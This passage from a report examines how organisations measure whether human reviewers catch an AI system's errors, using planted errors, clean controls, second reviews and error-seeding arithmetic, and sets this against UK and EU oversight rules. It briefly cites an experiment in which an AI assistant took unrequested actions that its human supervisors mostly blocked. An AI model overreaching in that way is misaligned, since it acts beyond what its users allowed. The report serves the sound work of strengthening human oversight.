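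The reviewers' 30% detection rate also doesn't show that they were more vigilant than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%. A paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong, whereas Anthropic's testers had only one, and a single serious flaw is reason enough to reject a paper. If each error had an independent 29% chance of detection, 95% of reviewers would find at least one. The true share is probably lower, since a reviewer who misses one error is likely to be worse at finding the others too. Still, the share of errors people find can be far below the share of flawed items they stop. For example, a clerk checking a forged claim with a wrong date, an altered photograph and a false address needs to notice only one of them to refuse payment.

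Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. This gives little support to the possibility that reviewers stopped listing errors once they had found a fatal one, which would make 30% an underestimate. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

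Two of the trial's three groups received training, either face to face or from a self-study package, but it had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors. A short course probably won't raise an insurer's low detection rate by much.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran a similar test on AI systems, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Combining them therefore helped much more than adding people to Anthropic's classifier would have.

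The best system's 71% shouldn't be compared directly with the BMJ reviewers' 30%, because the papers and the errors were different and Litvak didn't count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. With an omission, nothing on the page is wrong, so the reader has to know what should be there. An insurer that tests its clerks only with altered figures won't learn whether they would notice a missing document.

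## How well planted errors stand in for real ones

A manager can use planted errors to estimate what share of the AI's own errors a clerk catches only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and the clerk works as usual while they are in the queue. If both assumptions hold, a clerk who rejects four of ten planted errors also catches about 40% of the real ones. Hospitals, airports and a crime laboratory have planted test items in real work, and their results show how either assumption can fail.

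### People miss more errors when errors are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

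Most of the effect seems to come from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things (d′) did not consistently change. The shift in threshold tended to be larger in small studies, so the average may be exaggerated.

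Raising the threshold can be sensible. Suppose a clerk has a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, counting an accepted error and a detrimental override as equally bad. The best the clerk can do depends on how often the AI is wrong:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

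The clerk is equally skilled in every row. A manager who tested this clerk on a batch in which 50% of the recommendations were wrong would measure a detection rate of 84%, but the clerk would catch only 32% of errors in ordinary work with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the prevalence effect among experts doing their jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known answers, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's routine breast screening. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after the last test case, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed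 in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The radiologists also raised false alarms on more of the healthy cases in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though chance could explain the difference. Together, the figures give a d′ of 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, while c fell from about 0.2 to −0.3. The radiologists were therefore more willing to report cancer in the laboratory, and may also have been somewhat better at recognising it. Their threshold moved much less than the ideal clerk's would have for the same change in prevalence, so the table probably overstates how far detection falls in practice.

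Rarity may not account for the whole gap between 30% and 12%. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and a false alarm didn't send a healthy woman for more tests. Evans and colleagues argue, plausibly, that real patients should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, but people also have less reason to avoid false alarms when there are no consequences.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that the 30% isn't the hospital's actual miss rate either, because the researchers chose the cases for the study. Some were cancers that a radiologist had overlooked the first time.

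How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes research using a game in which people looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An insurer's clerks might likewise catch the mistakes that the system makes every week and miss one that it makes twice a year.

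### Planting can raise the detection rate

Planting errors makes errors more common. Suppose a clerk handles 200 claims a week and the AI is wrong on two of them. If the manager adds ten planted errors, the share of wrong recommendations rises from 1% to almost 6%. A clerk who notices has good reason to become more suspicious, and may then catch more errors than in an ordinary week.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) showed that planting can have this effect. Students looked for the letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into the 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and still hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there.

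Planting targets mainly improved detection of the same kind of target. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. In a later version, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. Detection of the letter planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a rise that could be due to chance.

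Becker and colleagues used eye tracking to find out why. With planted targets, students looked at about as many letters as before, but looked first at those resembling the most frequently planted target. They also improved when they weren't told which displays were planted, so the improvement came mainly from seeing the target more often. An insurer that plants only forged invoices may therefore train its clerks to look for forgeries, and the detection rate it measures may not apply to other errors.

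Evans and colleagues planted cases slowly to avoid changing the radiologists' behaviour, but cancer prevalence still rose from about 0.3% to 1%. Those rates imply roughly 7,000 real mammograms with about 20 cancers, so more than two-thirds of the cancers the department saw during the study were planted. The researchers considered an increase from one very low rate to another too small to matter. They may be right, but the increase shows that planted errors can outnumber real ones even when they are added slowly.

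One solution is to plant errors permanently at a steady rate. The detection rate then reflects clerks' normal working conditions, and any extra vigilance from the planting is a benefit. A single week of heavy planting is more misleading. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen items.

In these experiments, people searched images, and they may respond differently when they review AI recommendations. In the experiment on an assistant's unrequested actions, people did not block more overreach when it made up a larger share of their prompts. But overreach was common in both groups, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when errors become rare.

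### Threat images at airports

Airports have planted errors on a much larger scale, with a system called threat image projection. As a real passenger's bag goes through the scanner, the software sometimes adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb from its library to the bag's X-ray, adjusting the colour and brightness to match. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fictional, and the system records whether the screener found it.

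EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate (the share of projected threats they detect) falls below a minimum.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the ratings suggest that 34% of the threats looked unrealistic. Some appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. Others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Threats looked unrealistic much more often when the software projected them onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into a bag (8%).

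Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch, so the 88% detection rate is probably too high for real threats. Even if screeners caught all 34 of the unrealistic images in every 100, they missed 12 of the other 66, so they detected at least 82% of those. The rate for real threats could be lower still, because a real bomb might look unlike anything in the library, and the screeners who rated the images had rarely seen real threats to compare them with.

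Screeners with higher scores also do better on a certification test of threat detection, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners even if they overstate how many real threats each would find. An insurer's planted errors might similarly show which clerks need help, but not how many of the system's errors they miss.

The comparison becomes less useful if people learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues began their study after an ethnographic researcher reported that screeners could identify some projected threats because they looked artificial. They warn that screeners might start to look for the software's flaws instead of for weapons. Screeners who did this could score well on the tests but still miss real weapons.

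Tests with real objects have the same weakness. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends people through checkpoints with hidden items. It explains in *Covert Testing* that when officers begin to discover its methods consistently, testers design new and harder ones. This keeps officers alert, but a fall in the pass rate may then reflect harder tests rather than worse screening. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the TSA had found the pass rates from one covert testing programme unreliable.

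Planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones. A manager who invents them may produce obscure errors that no AI would make, or crude ones that any clerk would notice. Reusing the AI's real errors avoids both problems. But the insurer knows about those errors because somebody caught them, so they may be easier to find than the ones nobody caught. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this bias by including cancers that a radiologist had missed and later screening revealed.

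### Announced and blind tests

People may work differently when they know that an item is a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, therefore sends its analysts invented cases that look like real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. Staff from a separate division prepare items such as blood with a known alcohol level, bullets from a known gun, and fingerprints from colleagues whom the local database lists under false names. They package the evidence as the police would and submit it through the usual channels. Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases belong to it.

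By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 invented cases and identified 51 of them as tests. Some had handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with their other hand. One set of fingerprints was "too good". One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a gun came from a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

Analysts who recognise a test might take extra care without telling anyone, and the results would then overstate how well they do ordinary work. The laboratory therefore gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a test, and charges one dollar for a wrong guess. The incentive helps the laboratory find flaws in its tests, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Clerks with the same incentive might spend their time looking for signs of a test,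 such as odd names or neat handwriting, instead of checking the recommendations.

The laboratory rated all 901 cases satisfactory, but in one of them an analyst and a supervisor both overlooked the ticked box for fingerprint work on a package of drugs. The laboratory responded by adding a third check.

A later report on the same laboratory shows how much a perfect record can depend on what counts as an error. In *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), Neuman, Hundl and colleagues studied 51 invented cases in which examiners decided whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. Examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But they called 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, or 43%, inconclusive. (The paper gives 40.3% because its total of 558 includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) Examiners called 74% of comparisons inconclusive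 when the items came from different guns.

The laboratory deliberately included some evidence with poor markings, and it doesn't count an inconclusive result as an error. That is reasonable when the markings can't settle the question, but investigators are still left without an answer. An insurer faces the same choice when a clerk sends a planted error to a specialist without accepting or rejecting it, and should decide before the test whether that counts as a detection.

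Houston's results don't show how much better analysts would have done on announced tests, because the laboratory didn't give them the same evidence in both announced and blind tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on announced ones. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent samples to 50 laboratories both openly and blind. The laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples, though the two sets of results were hard to compare. Both studies are old, but they suggest that a score from an announced test is a better measure of what people can do than of what they usually do.

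### Planted items with nothing wrong

Planted errors alone can't show whether a clerk rejects everything, so a test also needs clean controls, which are items whose recommendations are known to be right. The manager can use these to measure the false rejection rate.

The mammography study shows why a test needs clean controls. The radiologists did 18 percentage points better on the cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, but their false alarm rate on the 50 healthy cases may also have been seven points higher. If those differences held in ordinary screening, where about three women in 1,000 have cancer, radiologists who read as they did in the laboratory would find one more cancer for every 1,850 women screened and send about 130 more healthy women for further tests. The extra cancers found may be worth the extra tests, but nobody could judge that without knowing the false alarm rate.

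Chen and Howe nearly recommended a change to breast screening, but the results on clean cases made it unconvincing. In Australia, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader could do better if the workload also included many planted cancers. They tested the idea on volunteers who looked for letters, and then for blurred discs that resembled tumours. Planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and the volunteers knew that the researchers had added them.

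With more realistic images, volunteers found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms, and their d′ was about the same as with two readers. The detection rate alone would have made the new method look successful. Only 14 volunteers did the initial searching in each experiment (another 20 reviewed their findings), so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Even so, Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a trial in clinics.

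Clean controls should look as artificial as the planted errors. If every planted error involves an invented claimant but the clean controls are ordinary claims, a clerk who learns to recognise invented claimants could catch every error and accept every control without checking anything else. If the clean controls also have invented claimants, that clerk will reject them too, and the false rejection rate will be high. Evans and colleagues used invented identities for their healthy cases as well as for the cancers.

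### How many planted errors a test needs

A clerk who catches all ten planted errors may still miss a quarter of errors. If the clerk's true miss rate is 26%, the chance of catching ten in a row is 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 5%. The manager can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is no higher than about 26%. In general, if a clerk catches all n planted errors, the upper limit is

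1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for large n.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Mixed results are just as imprecise. If a clerk catches four of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 12% to 74%. Even the mammography study's 15 misses out of 50 are consistent with a miss rate from about 18% to 45% on cancers like those it used. An insurer would need about 100 planted errors before training and another 100 after it to have a good chance of noticing that the training had raised detection from 40% to 60%.

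A test with many judgements can provide less evidence than their number suggests. The Houston firearms results include 558 usable comparisons, but these come from only 51 cases, and an examiner may repeat the same mistake throughout a case. The 51 cases took five and a half years and involved 11 examiners, an average of fewer than five cases per examiner.

Planting errors more often would give an insurer a larger sample, but it could change how clerks work. If the AI is wrong on two of a clerk's 200 weekly claims, planting two more doubles the error rate. At that pace, planting 60 errors for one clerk would take 30 weeks. Spreading them across 15 clerks would take two weeks, but each clerk would get only four, so the result would be an average for the office. Evans and colleagues accepted this limitation and treated the whole radiology department as one reader.

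### What planting costs

The most serious risk is that a planted error has real consequences. If a clerk approves a forged claim that the manager planted, the insurer must stop the payment without alerting the clerk. It must also keep the claim out of its fraud statistics and the data it uses to retrain the AI.

Other organisations have used similar safeguards. In the mammography study, the test cases had fictitious names and could not enter the official results. A radiologist who tried to file a final report of an abnormality learned that the case was a test, so nobody would call in a patient who didn't exist. Houston's laboratory limits its fingerprint tests to property and nonviolent crimes, because examiners search for those prints only in the local database. When it submits a test under a real police officer's name, it tells the officer, who might otherwise reveal the test if an analyst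 phoned with a question. Anthropic avoided the problem in its dangerous-command experiment by changing only the text of the prompt.

The person who plants an error can also get the answer wrong. Houston's quality staff once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine while preparing it, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. If a careful clerk accepts a planted error, the insurer should therefore check that it really is an error before recording a miss.

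Planting also takes time. Houston aims for invented cases equal to about 5% of each section's casework. At that rate, a clerk who handles 1,000 claims a month would get 50 more. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. Materials cost little in most sections, but the laboratory spent almost $29,000 on blood samples in 2018. Extra vigilance takes time too. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when they knew the researchers had planted many targets, and 13.5 seconds otherwise.

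GAO found that some American airports had not submitted their threat image projection results to the TSA's national database, which limited how far the TSA could use them to improve training. Missing results could also bias an average if offices that perform badly are less likely to report.

Clerks may resent hidden tests, especially if low scores lead to discipline. We have little evidence on how common this is. Hundl and colleagues list winning the support of staff, police and prosecutors among their biggest challenges. But Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said that projected threats made their work more engaging. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect that screeners would take their scores more seriously if fewer of the images looked unrealistic. An insurer can probably reduce resentment by telling clerks that it plants errors, but not which claims are tests. The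 radiologists in the mammography study had agreed to take part and still didn't recognise the cases.

### The case for planting errors

Despite these faults, planting errors gives an organisation correct answers that it would otherwise get late or never. A cancer that a radiologist misses may not be found until the next screening, a year or two later. Even then, experts disagree about whether it was visible on the earlier image. Evans and colleagues report that reviews of earlier images have put the miss rate between 10% and 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer already knew about the later cancer. With a planted case, the hospital knows the answer before the radiologist opens the file. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use planted cases for routine audits.

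Waiting for real errors is even less practical at airports. Bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener could work an entire career without encountering one, so the TSA could never calculate a detection rate from real attempts.

Planting can also uncover faults unrelated to an individual's attention. Houston's invented cases pass through every stage that real evidence does, from the police property room to the final report. In one case, the analyst captured only some of the text messages on a phone, which revealed that the laboratory's written procedure for copying them was not detailed enough. An insurer might similarly learn that its software hides a document that clerks need.

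Many faults in planted errors distort comparisons between detection rates less than they distort the rates themselves. If an insurer's planted errors are somewhat too easy to spot, a detection rate of 70% may overstate how many real errors its clerks catch. But if the rate falls to 40% after the insurer doubles the clerks' workload, the clerks are probably missing more real errors too, provided the sample is large enough and the planted errors are similar and equally frequent before and after the change. To estimate how many more, the insurer also has to know how often its AI is wrong.

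## Combining the measures to estimate accepted errors

The insurer can estimate its AI's accuracy, so it doesn't have to know it beforehand. It can count the clerk's rejections in the log, use planted errors to measure the clerk's detection rate, and audit a small sample of the clerk's decisions to see which were right. From these figures, it can estimate how many errors the clerk accepted.

### Error seeding

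Software testers had a similar problem in the 1970s. They knew how many bugs they had found in a program but not how many were left. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed adding known bugs before testing began, a method called error seeding. If the testers found most of the added bugs, they had probably found most of the original ones too.

Suppose the insurer's system makes 1,000 recommendations, and the manager mixes in 20 more that are known to be wrong. The clerk rejects 16 of the 20, a detection rate of 80%, and also catches 40 of the system's own errors. If the clerk caught the system's errors at the same rate, there were 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 of them, and the clerk accepted the other 10.

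The manager can't get the figure of 40 from the log, because a clerk may reject a recommendation that was right. A tester who sees a program crash, by contrast, has clearly found a bug. Suppose the clerk is reviewer A, who rejected 59 of the 1,000 recommendations. Somebody has to check those 59 files to learn that 40 of the overrides were corrective and 19 detrimental. If the manager counted all 59 as caught errors, the estimate would rise to 74 errors, 15 of them accepted.

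Twenty planted errors are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the clerk catches 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 56% to 94%, so the number of accepted errors could be anywhere from 2 to 31.

### When real errors are harder to spot

Error seeding assumes that the clerk catches real errors as often as planted ones, which may well be false if the planted errors look artificial. The estimate changes quickly without that assumption:

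| How often the clerk catches real errors, compared with planted ones | Detection rate on real errors | Estimated real errors | Estimated accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| Three-quarters as often | 60% | 67 | 27 |
| Half as often | 40% | 100 | 60 |
| A quarter as often | 20% | 200 | 160 |

In every row, the clerk caught 16 of 20 planted errors and 40 real errors, so you can't tell from those two counts which row is true.

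The manager can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of error. Suppose the planted errors were ten wrong amounts, all of which the clerk caught, and ten missing documents, of which the clerk caught six. If the 40 real errors the clerk caught were ten wrong amounts and 30 missing documents, the estimate is 10 ÷ 1 + 30 ÷ 0.6 = 60 real errors, with 20 accepted. The pooled estimate was only 50 because missing documents, which the clerk is worse at spotting, made up a larger share of the estimated real errors than of the planted ones. But ten planted errors of each kind are too few for a reliable estimate, and the manager can only plant the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

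### Solving for the AI's accuracy

If the manager has a false rejection rate from clean controls, the acceptance formula from earlier offers another way to estimate accuracy. It links the acceptance rate A, the AI's accuracy p, the detection rate d and the false rejection rate f, so any three of them determine the fourth:

p = (A − 1 + d) / (d − f)

For reviewer A, the AI's accuracy is (0.941 − 1 + 0.8) / (0.8 − 0.02) = 0.741 / 0.78 = 0.95, so the AI was wrong on 50 of the 1,000 claims. The reviewer accepted 20% of those, or 10, which matches the estimate from error seeding.

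When the AI is usually right, a small mistake in f greatly changes the estimate of how often it was wrong, because f applies to nearly all the recommendations. If the false rejection rate were actually 1% instead of 2%, the AI would have been wrong 62 times, and if it were 3%, 38 times. At 5.9%, false rejections would account for every override, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%. Any higher rate gives an accuracy above 100%, a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

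Measuring f precisely takes many clean controls. If the clerk rejects two of 100, the 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7% is far too wide. Even with 20 rejections out of 1,000 controls, the estimate of the AI's errors would range from 37 to 59, before allowing for uncertainty in d. Checking the 59 overrides is much less work than running more controls, so the formula is more useful as a cross-check than as the main estimate.

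The formula fails when d is close to f. Reviewer B rejected 5.9% of recommendations at random, so d and f were equal, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Someone who rejects at random accepts the same share of recommendations however accurate the AI is, so the acceptance rate contains no information about accuracy. Small errors in measuring d or f can then change the estimate greatly. If the manager measured B's detection rate as 7% and false rejection rate as 5.8%, the AI would appear to be right 92% of the time. If the measured false rejection rate were 5% instead, the estimate would fall to 55%.

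### An independent second review

To find out whether planted errors are too easy to catch, the manager needs to look for real errors among the recommendations the clerk accepted. A second reviewer can decide a sample of accepted and overridden claims without seeing the AI's recommendation or the clerk's decision. Comparing the second reviewer's decisions with the AI's recommendations shows how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong and how many of the overridden ones were right.

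Suppose a second reviewer reads all 59 overridden claims and a random 200 of the 941 accepted ones, and finds that 40 overrides were corrective, 19 were detrimental, and two of the 200 accepted recommendations were wrong. At that rate, about nine of the 941 accepted recommendations are wrong, so the clerk caught 40 of about 49 real errors, or 81%. The clerk also rejected 19 of about 951 right recommendations, so f is 2%. The clerk caught 80% of the planted errors, so they seem about as hard to catch as real ones. If the second reviewer had found eight errors in the 200, the detection rate on real errors would be only about 52%, and the planted errors would look too easy.

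The audit covered every override but only about a fifth of the acceptances, so the manager has to scale up the accepted claims before combining them with the overrides. Pooling the 259 files without scaling would give a detection rate of 95% (40 of 42) and a false rejection rate of 9% (19 of 217), both far too high.

Finding two errors in an audit of 200 accepted claims is consistent with a total of 2 to about 30 accepted errors. The audit is therefore about as imprecise as a test with 20 planted errors, but it has the advantage of using the AI's own mistakes.

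A second reviewer who wrongly objects to just 1% of correct recommendations would raise two false alarms in those 200 files, as many as there are real errors, so a specialist should settle each disagreement. Second reviewers also miss errors, and Berger and colleagues found that people working independently often make the same mistake as the AI.

If the second reviewer reads all 1,000 files, the manager can estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose the clerk caught 40 errors and the second reviewer finds 30, including 24 that the clerk caught. The second reviewer's 30 serve the same purpose as planted errors. The clerk caught 80% of them, so the clerk's 40 are probably 80% of a total of 50. Together, the two people found 46, which leaves four that neither noticed. Biologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that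 the two people miss errors independently. If both catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the estimate will be too low.

### What different combinations suggest

A manager can use the acceptance rate, a planted-error test and an audit of overrides together to narrow down what is happening. In the table below, "corrective" means that more than half of the overrides were corrective. Each office must set its own cut-offs for high and low acceptance and detection. The interpretations are inferred from the arithmetic, and the last column gives a finding that would overturn each one.

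| Acceptance | Planted errors caught | Overrides | Likeliest reading | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Most | Corrective | The AI is usually right and the clerk checks well | A second review finds many accepted errors of a kind nobody planted |
| High | Most | Not corrective | The AI is so rarely wrong that false rejections outnumber its errors | A second review of accepted claims finds that the AI is often wrong |
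| High | Few | Corrective | The clerk rejects only obvious errors and lets others through | A second review finds few accepted errors, so the planted ones were too hard |
| High | Few | Not corrective | The clerk is barely checking | The clerk misses the same errors when asked to look for them, so the task is too hard |
| Low | Most | Corrective | The AI is often wrong and the clerk makes up for it | Someone who hasn't seen the clerk's reasons judges many of the overrides wrong |
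| Low | Most | Not corrective | The clerk distrusts a good AI | The clerk had information the auditor lacked, such as a phone call with the claimant |
| Low | Few | Corrective | The AI is often wrong and many errors get through | A second review finds few accepted errors |
| Low | Few | Not corrective | The clerk overrides often but in the wrong cases, and makes decisions worse | The logged reasons show that most overrides had nothing to do with errors, such as withdrawn claims |

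The second row can look alarming even when the clerk is doing well. For example, if the AI is wrong on five of 1,000 claims, a clerk as skilled as reviewer A will make four corrective overrides and about 20 detrimental ones. The mostly corrective overrides in the seventh row are not evidence of skill, because if the AI were wrong more than half the time, random rejections would also be mostly corrective.

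### What review time adds

Most software already records how long a file stays open, so collecting review times takes almost no extra work. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), provides a starting point. Its *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020), a consultation draft, advised organisations to work out and document how long a meaningful review should take.

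The manager can use that figure to prove that some claims weren't properly reviewed. If a proper review takes ten minutes, a clerk who decides 80 claims in an eight-hour day can't have properly reviewed more than 48 of them. The cause may be the workload rather than the clerk, and the same draft suggests reassessing staffing when people have to make too many decisions in a short time.

A long review time is much weaker evidence, because the clerk may have left the file open during lunch, or may have read every page and missed the error. Short times can mislead too. The people who supervised the AI assistant spent about eight seconds per action and still blocked most of the overreach.

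The variation in a clerk's review times may be more informative than the average. A clerk who reads the files should usually take longer over 40 pages than over two, while one who approves them unread may take the same time over both. Unusually short or uniform times don't prove that a clerk isn't reading, since an experienced clerk may know which page matters, but the manager could use them to choose extra files for the second review. The manager should keep those files separate from the random sample, because including them would probably make the estimate of accepted errors too high.

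### What UK guidance asks for

UK law treats a significant decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The person affected can then contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Refusing an insurance claim could count as a significant decision, so the insurer has a legal reason to know whether its clerks are really checking the AI's recommendations.

The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that a key part of monitoring is analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated. With a 97% acceptance rate, the insurer would therefore need other evidence that its clerks were checking, although the rate is not a failure in itself.

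Organisations' own descriptions of their checking are weak evidence. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. These answers don't show how many errors the checks caught.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, tells organisations to keep a log of overrides and the reasons for them. The reasons help an auditor separate overrides that corrected an error from those made for another purpose. But if clerks must write an explanation only when they override, accepting becomes the easier choice. The ICO's guidance on individual rights recommends training reviewers to explain acceptances as well. To limit the extra work, an insurer could ask clerks to explain acceptances only on a random sample of claims.

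The toolkit also suggests planting errors, which it calls "mystery shopping", after shops' practice of sending in staff disguised as customers. It confusingly says that "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this wording describes a test only of reviewers who have already disagreed, which would show whether they could be talked out of an override. The 2020 draft more clearly describes periodically giving reviewers misleading data that should lead them to disagree with the AI, so the later wording is probably an editing mistake.

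Neither version mentions clean controls, so a reviewer who rejected everything would pass. The toolkit lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider, and the ICO's main guidance on human oversight doesn't mention it. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the ICO's good-practice recommendations if they comply with the law in another way, according to the ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023).

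### Rubber-stamped rejections in recruitment

The ICO has found that people may review some recommendations properly and rubber-stamp others. According to Inside Privacy, its findings on recruitment draw on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers thought their software only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

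In one case study, software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager looked mainly at the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager submitted them.

An overall acceptance rate could hide the fact that a reviewer never overrides one kind of recommendation. Suppose the software recommends interviewing 40 candidates and rejecting 60. The manager turns down 20 of the 40 and rejects the other 60 as recommended. The overall override rate is 20%, which looks like active scrutiny, but the override rate for recommended rejections is zero. An employer should calculate the rates separately for each kind of recommendation and plant errors in each. In this example, it could invent a strong candidate, mark them as a recommended rejection, and see whether the manager notices.

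The employers took part voluntarily and may not be typical. The ICO judged how they reviewed candidates but didn't estimate how many good candidates they wrongly rejected.

### The UK's draft guidance on automated decisions

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. One chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the human should have the training and authority to change the outcome, and should consider the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. A second review of claims that clerks have already decided doesn't have this problem, because it tests the clerks' checking instead of replacing it.

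This standard conflicts with accepting recommendations on small claims unread, which can make economic sense. Under the draft, those decisions could count as solely automated if they had significant effects. The insurer might still be allowed to decide claims without reading the recommendations, but it would have to give claimants the legal safeguards, including the right to contest the decision.

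The guidance isn't final. The consultation closed in May, and the ICO's *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" as the publication date. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

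### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, and must be able to override that output. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

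The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that a duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clerk who knows about automation bias may still approve 80 claims a day unread because the workload leaves no time to read them. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, which is another reason to doubt that awareness will be enough.

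Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. This resembles an independent second review, but it covers only the matches the system reports, so it wouldn't reveal the people the system failed to identify.

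The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, which is closer to something an organisation can measure. It doesn't offer this definition as a legal interpretation. By that standard, reviewer A's oversight was meaningful and reviewer B's was not, because A improved on the AI's accuracy and B reduced it.

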